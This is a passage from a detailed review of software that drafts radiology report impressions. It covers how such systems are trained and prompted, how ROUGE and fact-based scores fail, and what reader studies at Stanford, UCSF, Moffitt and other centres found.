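$$s = \frac{\text{number of matching labels}}{\text{number of labels}}$$

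The reward for a draft is a weighted sum of $s$ and ROUGE-L. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs with a high reward more probable. For each report, the program generates one draft by sampling at random and another by taking the most likely word at each step. Suppose the two drafts have equal ROUGE-L scores and the second matches seven of nine labels. If the sampled draft matches eight, it has the higher reward, so the program makes its words more probable. If the sampled draft matches only six, the program makes its words less probable. The final loss keeps the next-word loss as a third term, because training on rewards alone can produce unreadable text.

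The researchers compared the systems on factual F1. For each observation, this score combines the share of the draft's positive labels that are correct with the share of the radiologist's positive labels that the draft also includes.

| Training | Factual F1, Stanford | Factual F1, Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word loss only | 55.9 | 69.3 |
| Plus ROUGE-L reward | 63.2 | 73.3 |
| Plus factual reward | 65.9 | 75.4 |
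| Plus both rewards | 64.5 | 74.8 |

Most of the gain came from the ROUGE-L reward, which doesn't measure factual accuracy. Training on whole drafts apparently helped regardless of the reward, partly because the network wrote fewer safe, generic sentences. On Stanford's validation reports, 34% of the original network's drafts contained "no significant interval change", compared with 17% of the radiologists' impressions. After training with both rewards, 24% of the network's drafts contained the phrase.

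The factual reward is an incomplete measure of faithfulness because it compares the draft with the radiologist's impression instead of the findings. A draft would therefore lose reward for including a true observation that the radiologist left out of the impression. The labeler was built for impressions and was less accurate on findings. Its labels also cover only whether something is present, so the reward does not penalize a wrong side, size or adjective. The reward is used only during training, and nothing checks the drafts that the finished network writes for new patients.

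Later researchers tried to close these gaps. *FactReranker* (2023) generates several candidate impressions, predicts which medical facts the impression should contain, and ranks the candidates by how well they match those facts. This moves the check to the drafting stage, but the predicted facts can be wrong.

*RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) compares the impression with the findings directly. Its system drafts both sections from chest X-rays and earns a reward of 1 if every diagnosis in the impression also appears in the findings, and 0 otherwise. An impression without any diagnosis would pass this test, so a second reward penalises omissions and false additions relative to the radiologist's impression, with more weight on dangerous conditions. On MIMIC-CXR, the largest of three public X-ray collections with published baselines, the consistency score was 0.747 after ordinary fine-tuning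 and 0.851 with the full set of rewards. Even after this training, therefore, some impressions contained a diagnosis missing from the system's own findings.

### Fine-tuning open models

The next design, which has also been superseded, replaced the special-purpose network with an open language model that had already learned from huge amounts of general text. Researchers then trained this model further on radiology reports. Serapio and colleagues used T5, an encoder-decoder model that learned from web pages by filling in missing stretches of text. They fine-tuned it on 282,525 CT, MRI and ultrasound reports from the University of California San Francisco Medical Center. T5 needs no second encoder for the background, since all the sections go in as one text. Because the model is open, a hospital can run it on its own computers and keep patient data in-house.

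They also tested it on 59,923 reports from a second hospital under the same institution, a trauma centre.

| Scan type | ROUGE-L, same hospital | ROUGE-L, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 46.5 | 40.7 |
| MRI | 44.2 | 37.9 |
| Ultrasound | 51.0 | 24.6 |

The ultrasound score halved, although both hospitals use structured reporting. A model trained on past reports learns the habits of the people who wrote them, so the drop may reflect different wording as much as worse content. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere should expect some of this loss unless it trains the model further on its own reports.

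AuntMinnie's *Radiology-specific LLM generates professional report impressions* describes a similar Chinese project from 2024. The developers took a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained it further on 20 gigabytes of medical and general text. They then fine-tuned it on a smaller set that included 800 radiology reports. The model covered X-rays, mammograms, CT and MRI.

Few departments have hundreds of thousands of reports on one type of scan, and *Chatbots in Radiology* notes that data for fine-tuning are often scarce in subspecialties such as neuroradiology. To get around this, Lyu and colleagues started with T5-type models that had learned from clinical notes and added a stage called mid-training on chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital. In this stage, the training program hid stretches of text and the model learned to fill them in. The researchers then fine-tuned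 the models on reports from Indiana.

With only five Indiana reports for fine-tuning, the smallest model scored 0.10 on ROUGE-L without mid-training and 0.47 with it. With all the training reports, the gain shrank to 0.03 for the smallest model and 0.02 for the largest. Mid-training is therefore useful for a department with few reports. Part of the gain may come from the format of the mid-training text, which joined each report's findings to its impression, so the models had already seen impressions follow findings.

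These models also can only take input up to a certain length. Lyu and colleagues cut the input after 512 tokens, which is enough for a chest X-ray report but would drop the end of a long CT report. The draft impression would then omit any abnormality described after the cutoff, except by chance.

Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next word, so the model learns to write what a radiologist at that hospital would probably have written. The findings usually support that text, but fine-tuning doesn't guarantee it, and the risk of an unsupported impression is greatest when a case departs from the usual pattern.

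### Steering a general-purpose model with a prompt

A general-purpose model such as GPT-4.1 needs no training on radiology reports, because the user describes the task in a written instruction, the prompt. For example, the prompt that Phadke and colleagues published gives the model the role of an assistant that writes radiology impressions and lists six steps: analyse the input, select the important findings, draft the impression without adding new information or numbers, keep it concise, check every number, and use phrases such as "no acute findings" where they fit.

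The prompt then asks for an analysis followed by the impression itself. The analysis lists the key findings with exact quotations, labels them as normal or abnormal, ranks them by clinical importance and explains what to leave out. Writing the analysis first lets the model rank the findings before it writes the impression, and the quotations link that ranking to the report. The software can then keep only the impression.

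The prompt ends with reminders, including one not to invent information that isn't in the findings. The design has no stronger safeguard for faithfulness, and the model may not follow the reminder. The program doesn't check the quotations against the findings or the impression against the analysis, although it would be easy to automate a check that each quotation appears in the findings.

A model may not follow its prompt closely. GPT-4.1's prompt includes three requests for a concise impression, yet the model's drafts averaged 75 words, nearly twice the length of the radiologists' own impressions. In the published example, a cancer patient has a stable scan after liver surgery. The radiologist wrote two lines, while GPT-4.1 wrote seven, including one on mild diverticulosis, a common and usually harmless bowel condition. The prompt also includes an instruction to consider the radiologist's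 style, but no name or earlier reports from which the model could infer it.

Adding examples to the prompt is one remedy. Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11,998 Mayo Clinic reports on CT pulmonary angiograms in *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*. They set aside 599 reports as test cases and turned the findings of the rest into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. For each test case, the program added the findings and impressions of the 3, 5 or 10 most similar past reports to the prompt. GPT-4o's score on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, rose from 0.35–0.37 without examples to 0.44–0.47. Randomly chosen examples helped less, and the best results came with ten matched examples at temperature 0.

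Matched examples affect the style of the impression. For one negative scan, GPT-4o without examples wrote five points, covering the heart, the lymph nodes and some old calcified spots in the lungs. With matched examples, it wrote the same two short lines as the radiologist. For another scan, the radiologist wrote only that the chest was negative, but the model listed nine points, including a 12 mm thyroid nodule for which it advised an ultrasound. That draft gets a ROUGE score near zero, though some doctors would want to know about the nodule.

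The Mayo researchers split the data by report rather than by patient, so some test patients may have had an earlier report among the examples, which would make the task easier. Retrieval also puts text about other patients in the prompt, and a model could copy details from it into the draft. A radiologist reviewed the 50 lowest-scoring drafts from each model and found invented findings in 5 of the drafts by GPT-4o and 9 of those by Llama 3.1, an open model. Because the review covered only the lowest-scoring drafts, these counts aren't error rates for the method.

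Newer general-purpose models keep closer to their source. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) tested six models on a related task, rewriting impressions in plain language for patients. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were highly faithful to the facts and rarely made any up. But a summary could be faithful to the facts without keeping the original degree of certainty, and models had trouble preserving some details, including expressions of doubt. The phrase "may be artefact" in the invented chest CT is an example of such an expression.

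### Models fitted to one radiologist

Custom models are fine-tuned for individual radiologists. Rad AI's model was trained on two to five years of past reports by each of the four radiologists in a study by Phadke and colleagues. The company combines it with other models and data transformations, which are proprietary. The study compared Rad AI's system with GPT-4.1 on 200 reports that were new to both, giving each the same input.

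| Source of the impression | Words | Separate points | Seconds to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 41.2 | 2.9 | not measured |
| Custom model | 34.2 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 with prompt | 75.1 | 6.3 | 11.6 |

The custom model wrote the same number of points as the radiologists without any instruction about length, because it had learned what they usually leave out. GPT-4.1 presumably took longer partly because it also wrote the analysis. The radiologists preferred the custom model's drafts to GPT-4.1's, while the oncologists had no clear preference. The comparison wasn't entirely even, since GPT-4.1 got no examples, and the Mayo results suggest that examples would have narrowed the gap in style.

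A model trained on one radiologist's reports also learns that radiologist's bad habits. If the radiologist never puts gallstones in the impression, the model will probably leave them out too, even when they explain the patient's pain. This training doesn't add a check of the draft against the findings, and it makes the draft more familiar, which may make it easier for the radiologist to accept without checking.

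In *Coarse-to-Fine Personalized LLM Impressions for Streamlined Radiology Reports*, Sun, Leong and Li (2025) propose personalizing impressions in stages. A model first writes a general draft, then uses prompts to refine it for a chosen audience as a brief version, bullet points, or a detailed version for experts. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, with radiologists' judgments of drafts as the reward.

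The experiment was much smaller than planned. The team had 957,134 reports from the University of Chicago and trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 500 of them. They used LoRA, which trains small added components and leaves the original model unchanged. Training took under 25 minutes on one graphics processor. With batches of two reports and at most 60 updates, it can't have used more than 120 of the 500. The team personalised impressions by audience, not by radiologist, and the paper gives no separate results for the human-feedback stage.

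Fine-tuning raised the model's ROUGE score from 0.385 to 0.420, but factual consistency fell from 0.68 to 0.612. The consistency score is a relevant measure because it comes from a second language model that estimates whether the impression follows from the findings. The paper's conclusion nevertheless reports improved factual consistency. The averages cover ten reports, too few to show that fine-tuning did harm, but they raise the concern that a draft can sound more like a radiologist's while becoming less faithful to the findings.

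Other researchers work on style alone. *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* (2026) observes that the field has concentrated on accuracy and paid little attention to whether generated reports follow radiologists' conventions. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses simulated readers, each defined by a written description of its preferences, to choose between two impressions of the same findings. Simulated readers are inexpensive, but only as realistic as their descriptions.

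### Findings from image-analysis software

Some findings can also come from software that measures or detects things in the images. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* describes RadGPT, which outlines tumours and nearby organs on CT scans and turns the outlines into structured and narrative reports with the tumour's size, volume and contact with blood vessels. In such a system, the language model only has to phrase the measurements.

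When one program detects abnormalities and a language model writes the report, the weak point is the translation between them. Niraula and Stubblefield (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Translate Machine Results to Human Results*, trained a detector to draw labelled boxes around abnormalities on chest X-rays. Their software converted each box into words, and GPT-3.5 wrote findings and an impression from those words. In one case, the patient had fluid around the left lung, but the draft placed it in the "right middle lung field".

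Both mistakes came from the conversion, not the language model. The conversion mixed up left and right because the patient's left side appears on the right of a standard chest X-ray. It also described the vertical position of a box by dividing the picture into thirds, although fluid normally collects at the bottom of the lung. GPT-3.5 then added its own error by stating that the lung had not collapsed and that the structures in the middle of the chest had not shifted. A box labelled as an effusion supports neither statement. The system's reports had an average similarity of 0.88 (out of 1) to radiologists' reports, so a high score of this kind does not mean that a report names the correct side. Departments that feed software measurements into a drafting tool need to test the conversion separately, with cases on both sides of the body.

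### Impressions in a fixed format

Other work structures the output rather than the input. Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation*, used GPT-4 to rewrite two large public collections of chest X-ray reports in a format where the impression is a numbered list, ordered from most to least clinically significant. They used the resulting 405,972 training examples to fine-tune and compare four models that draft text from images.

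Because the impressions were numbered lists, the researchers could test how well the models ranked points by importance. When they compared each draft with the reference as a whole, the best model scored 28.0 on ROUGE-L. When they compared the two point by point, first with first and second with second, its score fell to 16.8. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since one extra point at the top shifts every point below it, but the result suggests that the model was much better at finding the right content than at ranking it.

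The format removes every comparison with earlier scans, so a report describes only the current one. This is sensible for a model that receives a single examination, because it could only guess that a finding is "unchanged". In the invented chest CT, however, the format would delete the word "new" from the description of the nodule, and much of the reason for concern is that the nodule is new. Five radiologists reviewed a sample of the rewritten reports, but nearly all the training targets are radiologists' reports rewritten by GPT-4, so the models also train on any errors it introduced.

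### In the report editor

Commercial tools draft the impression inside the radiologist's dictation software. Microsoft's *Smart Impression* describes a feature of the dictation program PowerScribe One that drafts the impression and, according to the company, matches the radiologist's dictation style. By default, it runs only when the radiologist requests it with a button, right-click menu, voice command or keyboard shortcut. The radiologist can also switch to an automatic mode, which drafts the impression once and doesn't update it after later edits to the findings unless the radiologist runs it again.

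The program puts the draft in the first field it recognises as the impression, or adds an impression field if the template lacks one. The draft replaces any text already in the field, including anything the radiologist dictated there, but dictation outside the field stays. For example, a radiologist who notes a telephone call in the impression field and then generates a draft will have to dictate the note again.

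Recommendations can have their own field, but it must come after the impression, or the tool produces an error message instead of a draft. The template must also keep findings and impression in separate sections, so a department with older templates may have to rearrange them before the tool works.

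## How do automatic impressions compare with those radiologists write?

Researchers compare draft impressions with radiologists' own in two ways. A program can measure how closely a draft matches the impression the radiologist wrote for the same findings, or doctors can read and rate the impressions. A program can score thousands of drafts, but the usual scores agree poorly with doctors' judgments. Doctors judge the content itself, though they often disagree about the same draft.

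### Counting shared words

Most papers on impression drafting report ROUGE scores, usually including ROUGE-L. If the longest sequence of words that the draft shares, in order, with the radiologist's impression (the reference) has $L$ words, then:

$$P = \frac{L}{\text{words in draft}}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{\text{words in reference}}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Extra words in the draft lower $P$, and missing words lower $R$. Some papers multiply the result by 100.

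Suppose the radiologist wrote "No evidence of pulmonary embolism", which has five words.

| Draft | $L$ | $P$ | $R$ | ROUGE-L | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of pulmonary embolism | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | Opposite |
| No pulmonary embolism | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | Same |
| Negative for PE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same |

The only dangerous draft gets the highest score, because ROUGE gives "no" the same weight as "of".

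One Mayo Clinic draft scored 0.087 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, although it broadly agreed with the radiologist, who had written only that the chest CT angiogram was negative. Sorin and colleagues warn that such scores do not reliably detect negation errors or harmful omissions.

A ROUGE score is also hard to interpret on its own, since two good radiologists would not score perfectly against each other. The University of California San Francisco (UCSF) model of Serapio and colleagues scored 46.5 out of 100 on CT reports when compared with impressions that radiologists had written separately. In a smaller test on chest CT, radiologists could edit the model's drafts, which scored 84 against the edited versions. The original radiologists' impressions, edited in the same way, scored 89. Much of the shortfall in the first score therefore seems to come from wording. However, the scores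 in the smaller test could be inflated if radiologists left in sentences they would not have written themselves.

In *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023) compared 30 automatic metrics with physicians' ratings. A nuclear medicine physician rated impressions drafted by four models for 200 PET reports. The researchers then calculated how closely each metric's ranking of the drafts matched the physician's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. ROUGE-L reached 0.398. The best metric, a version of BARTScore that the team had fine-tuned on PET reports, reached 0.568. BARTScore uses a language model to estimate how probable one text is, given another. A second physician rated 20 of the cases, and the two physicians' ratings correlated at 0.654, so they did not fully agree with each other either.

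### Checking facts and meaning

Other scores depend less on exact wording. BERTScore compares words by their embeddings, so "embolus" and "embolism" count as a near match. CheXbert, a successor to the labeler that the Stanford team used as a training reward, uses a similar fixed list of observations. RadGraph extracts body parts, observations and the relations between them. RadCliQ combines several scores into one estimate of the error rate.

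Fact-based scores can catch a dropped "no" if they cover the finding. CheXbert would miss the error in the example above because its list of findings does not include pulmonary embolism. RadGraph should catch it because it records whether each observation is present, absent or uncertain.

These scores were uneven in a test on 25 chest X-rays. In *Evaluation of GPT-4's Chest X-Ray Impression Generation* (Ziegelmayer, Marka and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote impressions from the findings, the image, or both, and four radiologists rated each one for coherence, factual consistency, comprehensiveness and potential harm.

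| Source of the impression | Radiologists' rating (out of 20) | CheXbert | RadGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 18.47 | reference | reference |
| GPT-4, findings only | 16.95 | 0.417 | 0.168 |
| GPT-4, findings and image | 15.54 | 0.523 | 0.197 |
| GPT-4, image only | 10.97 | 0.471 | 0.038 |

Impressions generated from the image alone had higher CheXbert scores than those generated from the findings, although radiologists rated the image-only impressions far lower. The image-only impressions also had the lowest RadGraph scores, which matches the radiologists' ratings, but both scores were higher for impressions generated from the image and findings together than for those from the findings alone. For impressions that GPT-4 wrote from the findings, the automatic scores either had no significant correlation with the radiologists' ratings or were negatively correlated with them.

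In the same study, the radiologists also guessed who had written each impression. They gave an average score of 18.11 to impressions they believed a human had written and 13.41 to those they attributed to AI. The researchers interpret the gap as bias, which would make the ratings less reliable. Part of it may be accurate judgment, because the image-only impressions were the worst and the radiologists recognised 87% of them as AI text. They recognised only 61% of the impressions that GPT-4 wrote from the findings, which is not much better than guessing.

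### Fine-tuned models against radiologists

The earliest reader test was the 2018 Stanford study by Zhang and colleagues. A radiologist read 100 X-ray reports, each with the network's draft and the original human impression in random order. The radiologist judged 51 pairs roughly equal, preferring the human impression in 33 and the draft in 16.

The paper's abstract summarizes this result as 67% of drafts being at least as good as the human impression. But when the radiologist had a preference, it was for the human impression 67% of the time (33 of 49). If the two sources were equally good, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Ties are likely because many X-ray impressions are a single line, and a study with one reader can't separate quality from personal taste.

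PET reports are harder to summarise than chest X-ray reports, as their findings often run to 250 to 500 words rather than 40 to 70. Tie and colleagues fine-tuned the PEGASUS model on 31,370 PET reports, adding a marker identifying the physician so that the model could imitate each one's style. Three physicians then reviewed 24 reports each, half of which they had written themselves, and rated how useful the impressions were.

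| Impression | Average usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The physician's own | 4.75 |
| Draft in the physician's own style | 4.08 |
| Another physician's | 4.03 |

The drafts did as well as colleagues' impressions, but physicians clearly preferred their own writing to either. The comparison with colleagues is useful because impressions from any other source, human or automatic, will look worse when compared only with the raters' own.

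The drafts and the colleagues' impressions had similar average scores but lost points for different reasons. The drafts scored 2.58 out of 3 for factual correctness, compared with 2.97 for the physicians' own impressions, and also lost points for recommendations. Colleagues' impressions lost the most points for clarity and organisation. A wrong fact is more dangerous than an awkward layout, so the similar averages don't show that the drafts were as safe as the colleagues' impressions.

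At UCSF, five chest radiologists rated 60 chest CT impressions without seeing the scans, 40 written by the fine-tuned model and 20 by the original radiologists. The model's drafts averaged 3.56 out of 4 for clinical accuracy, compared with 3.75 for the radiologists' impressions, a statistically significant difference. The gap in style was similar (3.37 against 3.54) but not significant. The raters changed about 12 words in each draft and 6 in each human impression, and editing the drafts also seemed to take longer.

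The gap depended on the type of case. For acute findings, the drafts scored nearly as high as the radiologists' impressions (3.64 against 3.71). In a mixed group that included nodules and interstitial lung disease (inflammation or scarring of the lung tissue), they scored 3.40 against 3.86. The worst-rated draft named the wrong pattern of interstitial disease, a judgment the radiologists didn't fully agree on. These figures are tentative because the mixed group had only nine drafts and seven human impressions, and the two sets came from different patients.

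All 60 reports came from the main hospital. Nobody rated the drafts at the trauma centre, where the model's ROUGE scores fell. The models in the other two projects also scored lower on outside reports. The Stanford network's ROUGE-L score fell from 47.1 to 34.6 on chest X-ray reports from Indiana, and PEGASUS's fell by 29% on PET reports by physicians from other institutions. PEGASUS lost only 15% on the fine-tuned BARTScore, which agreed better with physicians. This suggests that unfamiliar wording explains part of the ROUGE-L drop.

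### GPT-4 and the doctors who receive reports

Sun, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model, in *Evaluating GPT-4 on Impressions Generation in Radiology Reports*. One senior radiologist and three trainees dictated reports on 50 chest X-rays. GPT-4 received the findings and a one-sentence prompt asking for a one-line impression. Three radiologists and two referring physicians then rated both the dictated and the generated impressions.

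The radiologists rated the human impressions more coherent, more comprehensive, more consistent with the findings and less harmful. They criticised GPT-4 for unsupported statements, missing information and false certainty. But the referring physicians found GPT-4's impressions more coherent and less harmful. All of these differences were statistically significant, but the paper's text gives no average scores, so it is hard to judge how large they were.

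The result probably understates what GPT-4 could do, because a one-line limit makes omissions likely and the model was given no examples of good impressions. Ziegelmayer and colleagues also point out that the paper doesn't report whether the raters were blinded to the source. Liu (2023) found that GPT-4's impressions were overall comparable with existing human ones, and that the model performed as well as the best fine-tuned systems when examples were added to the prompt.

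### Smart Impression at Mass General Brigham

Vendors have also had their products tested. Physicians at Mass General Brigham evaluated a drafting model that Nuance, the Microsoft company behind PowerScribe, had trained on 9.8 million radiology reports. The RSNA Daily Bulletin (2022) reported "near-perfect agreement" between the drafts and the radiologists' dictated impressions in chest imaging.

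Comparing automatic impressions with radiologists' own requires a definition of agreement. Phadke and colleagues complain that earlier evaluations were too lenient because they could count an impression as acceptable if it was helpful but needed major changes. They seem to mean a 2024 preprint on Smart Impression. Phadke and several co-authors work for Rad AI, a competitor, but the objection is sound, since a radiologist who has to rewrite a draft's main conclusion is unlikely to consider it a match.

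The hospital group, Mass General Brigham, was also a customer; a December 2023 announcement from Nuance named it among the organisations using Smart Impression (Imaging Technology News, 2023). That doesn't invalidate the test, and hospitals have good reason to check what they buy. But the developer supplied the model, and the favourable summary gives too little detail to show how the drafts would perform under a stricter standard.

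### PET/CT impressions against trainees

Most comparisons use impressions by qualified radiologists. A trainee's preliminary impression is also a fair benchmark, because a senior doctor has to check it, just like a draft from software. *Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions* (Khatami, Abbaspour-Raddakheli and colleagues, 2026) compared trainees' impressions with ChatGPT-4o's at the Ottawa Hospital. Trainees wrote the findings for 200 PET/CT reports and the impressions for 100 of them, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the other 100 impressions. Three nuclear medicine physicians rated the impressions without knowing the source.

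| Measure | ChatGPT-4o | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92% | 91% |
| Completeness (out of 5) | 4.52 | 4.09 |
| Organisation (out of 5) | 4.22 | 4.39 |
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.31 | 4.14 |
| Next step given where the rater expected one | 67 of 81 | 38 of 64 |

ChatGPT-4o's impressions were significantly more complete than the trainees' and significantly more likely to include a next step. The prompt explains part of this advantage, because it instructed ChatGPT-4o to suggest next steps and use fixed terms for certainty, while the trainees had no such instructions. The trainees also had access to patients' notes, pathology results and earlier scans, but the model and the raters had only the report. Trainees would therefore get no credit from the raters for using this extra information.

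The researchers describe ChatGPT-4o's correctness as noninferior, but they set no margin for how much worse it could be and still qualify. With 100 impressions from each source, a true difference of 7 or 8 percentage points in either direction would fit the data. According to the paper's abstract, accuracy came up in 74% of the raters' written criticisms of trainees and 19% of those of the AI, but the paper's own table lists three accuracy comments for each.

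### Getting the diagnosis right

A rating of a written impression mixes style with medical judgment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested only the judgment in *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*. They gave ten open models the findings from 4,293 brain MRI reports and scored only the diagnoses the models named. An answer counted as correct only if it covered every diagnosis in the reference.

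DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, was right for 87.1% of patients, while models with fewer than 10 billion parameters were right for only about 30%. This is a concern for hospitals that want to run a small model on their own computers, at least without fine-tuning, because the model may write fluent impressions but be unable to interpret the findings.

DeepSeek-R1 also did much better with structured findings. It was right for 72.0% of patients with the original free text, and for 87.1% after the researchers used a language model to structure the findings and added clinical information. The improvement comes from both changes together, but it is the best evidence so far that structure helps language models and not only rule tables.

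Six radiologists worked from the findings of 500 reports and got 74.6% of cases right on their own and 90.6% with DeepSeek-R1's suggestions. The first figure understates their ability, because radiologists normally have the images when they write the impression, but it shows that written findings can leave out information that even an expert needs to make a diagnosis.

### The Moffitt study

In the most detailed comparison, Phadke and colleagues at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida tested Rad AI's custom model and GPT-4.1 against radiologists. They randomly chose 200 CT reports on cancer patients, 50 by each of four abdominal radiologists, from a period when the hospital used no drafting software.

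Ten clinicians compared the three impressions for each report without knowing their sources. The four original radiologists rated their own 50 cases, at least six months after the last report. Three independent radiologists and three oncologists each rated 80 cases, so that two people in each group rated the same 40. Each clinician also chose a favourite for every case. The paper gives the differences between the shares of favourites, from which the shares themselves follow:

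| Clinicians | Radiologist's impression | Custom model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Independent radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

The original radiologists slightly preferred their own impressions to the custom model's, the independent radiologists were evenly split between the two, and the oncologists had no clear favourite among those two and GPT-4.1's. Both groups of radiologists rejected GPT-4.1's impressions by a wide margin. The detailed ratings, on scales from 1 to 3, show the reasons for these preferences.

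| Rating | Radiologist's impression | Custom model | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (independent radiologists) | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.91 |
| Correctness (independent radiologists) | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Conciseness (independent radiologists) | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 |
| Clarity (oncologists) | 2.79 | 2.76 | 2.92 |
| Clinical utility (oncologists) | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.69 |

GPT-4.1 matched or beat the others on everything except conciseness. Its impressions were nearly twice as long as the radiologists' and more than twice as long as the custom model's. The original radiologists rated its conciseness even lower, at 1.30. Half of the optional comments explaining a preference were about the level of detail.

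The original radiologists judged the custom model's shorter impressions slightly less complete than their own, rating them 2.74 against 2.87, a significant difference.

The oncologists didn't mind the longer text and found it slightly clearer, though no more useful. Sun and colleagues also found that referring physicians rated GPT-4 more favorably than radiologists did. The two studies included only five referring doctors in total, but the pattern makes sense. A radiologist already knows the findings and wants the impression to leave most of them out, while an oncologist may want some detail to avoid having to read the findings section. A department that lets only its radiologists choose a drafting tool could end up with shorter impressions than its referring doctors want.

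All groups rated potential harm as very low, between 1.01 and 1.21 on average, where 1 means little or none. The paper reports no significant difference in harm between human and AI impressions for either group of radiologists, but its table shows that the independent radiologists rated the extent of possible harm higher for the custom model than for the human impressions (1.21 against 1.12, P = 0.028). The table contains 42 comparisons, so one or two such results would be expected by chance, and this one is weak evidence of a real problem.

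Rad AI had a large stake in the result. According to Phadke and colleagues' declarations, the company funded the research and helped pay for publication. Five authors are or were its employees and may own shares, and two more have contracts with it. Its employees did the statistical analysis. According to TechTarget, the corresponding author is a Moffitt radiologist and the company's chief medical information officer. Phadke and colleagues declare that the company had no role in interpreting the data or preparing the manuscript, yet a Rad AI employee wrote the first draft and every author helped interpret the data.

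The blinding and the published prompt limit how far these interests could have affected the ratings. The interests could have had more influence on the study's design, which gave GPT-4.1 no examples of the radiologists' style. They may also have affected how the results were presented. Rad AI's *First Peer Reviewed Study to Evaluate AI Generated Impressions Demonstrates Radiologist Preference* presents the results as evidence that purpose-built AI can meet clinicians' expectations "in real-world settings". But the clinicians in the study read finished text outside their normal work, which the paper lists as a limitation.

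### When raters disagree

The Moffitt researchers measured how well raters agreed on the 40 shared cases in each group. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Question | Raters | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | Independent radiologists | 0.67 |
| Completeness | Independent radiologists | 0.30 |
| Correctness | Independent radiologists | 0.03 |
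| Favourite impression | Independent radiologists | 0.03 |
| Favourite impression | Oncologists | 0.29 |
| Clarity | Oncologists | 0.05 |
| Clinical utility | Oncologists | −0.09 |

Two experienced abdominal radiologists agreed on correctness no more often than chance would predict. However, alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be misleading when nearly all ratings are the same, as they were here. If two raters each mark 10 of 100 impressions as faulty, with only one in common, they agree on 82 of the 100 because both consider most impressions fine. But alpha is about 0, because two people who picked 10 impressions at random would agree just as often.

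This weakens the claim that the custom model is about as good as a radiologist. The noisier the raters' marks, the more easily a real difference can disappear. In the extreme case, if raters marked correctness at random, a bad model would get the same average score as a good radiologist. The similar correctness scores at Moffitt may mean that the three sources were equally correct, or that the ratings were too noisy to show a difference. The finding about length is much firmer, because the raters agreed fairly well on conciseness and the difference was large.

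The researchers attribute the disagreement to legitimate differences in clinical judgment and preference. That convincingly explains why raters chose different favourite impressions, since some readers like more detail than others. It is less convincing for correctness, because whether an impression contradicts the findings should not depend on taste. The researchers deliberately did not train the raters on the scales, to capture their natural opinions, so some of the disagreement may come from different ideas of what "correct" covers. One rater might lower the correctness score for an omitted lymph node, while another counts the omission under completeness.

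Small samples add to the uncertainty. The original radiologists preferred their own impressions to the custom model's by 9 percentage points, which the paper treats as not significant. A rough 95% interval runs from about 5 points in the custom model's favour to about 23 points in the radiologists' favour, so the data are consistent with either no preference or a clear preference for human impressions.

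Other studies report better agreement, though their measures are not directly comparable. At UCSF, the five readers' agreement was 0.67 for clinical accuracy and 0.57 for style, where 1 is perfect. Khatami and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71, but they calculated it from 20 cases at most. Unsupported statements may be especially hard to agree on. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* compared GPT-5, as an automatic judge, with two radiology experts on plain-language summaries. Agreement was lowest on hallucinations, even between the two experts.

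### Newer models

Stronger models have since replaced all the general-purpose models in these reader studies, which were GPT-4 (2023), GPT-4o (2024), and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 (2025). The fine-tuned models at UCSF and in the PET study were built on even older designs. The custom model in the Moffitt study may also differ from the one Rad AI now sells.

Newer models probably make fewer mistakes in diagnosis, since accuracy rose steeply with model size in the brain MRI study. They may not match a department's style any better, because a model can learn local habits only from examples or instructions. The Moffitt scales would also barely show an improvement in correctness, because the independent radiologists already rated GPT-4.1 at 2.88 out of 3.

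## Does an automatic impression save the radiologist time?

A draft impression can be as good as the radiologist's own and still save no time, because the radiologist has to read it, check it and often change it before signing. Drafts probably save about ten to twenty seconds each on long CT and MRI reports, and may save nothing on short reports. Nearly all the timings behind this estimate come from companies that sell the software, so it is more likely too high than too low.

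### Adding up the seconds

Without software, the radiologist composes the impression and dictates it. With software, the radiologist waits for a draft, reads it and edits it. For one report:

$$\text{time saved} = (\text{composing} + \text{dictating}) - (\text{waiting} + \text{reading} + \text{editing})$$

This estimate has to combine figures from different hospitals, so it is only an illustration. The radiologists' impressions at Moffitt averaged 41 words, which would take about 16 seconds to dictate at an assumed but ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. Phadke and colleagues timed the software there but not the radiologists, and the custom model took 1.9 seconds per draft. At UCSF, radiologists spent an average of 18.3 seconds editing drafts from a different model. If that includes reading them, using a draft takes about 20 seconds, so it saves time only when the radiologist would have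 spent roughly 4 seconds or more composing the impression, in addition to dictating it.

The break-even point moves a lot with the assumptions.

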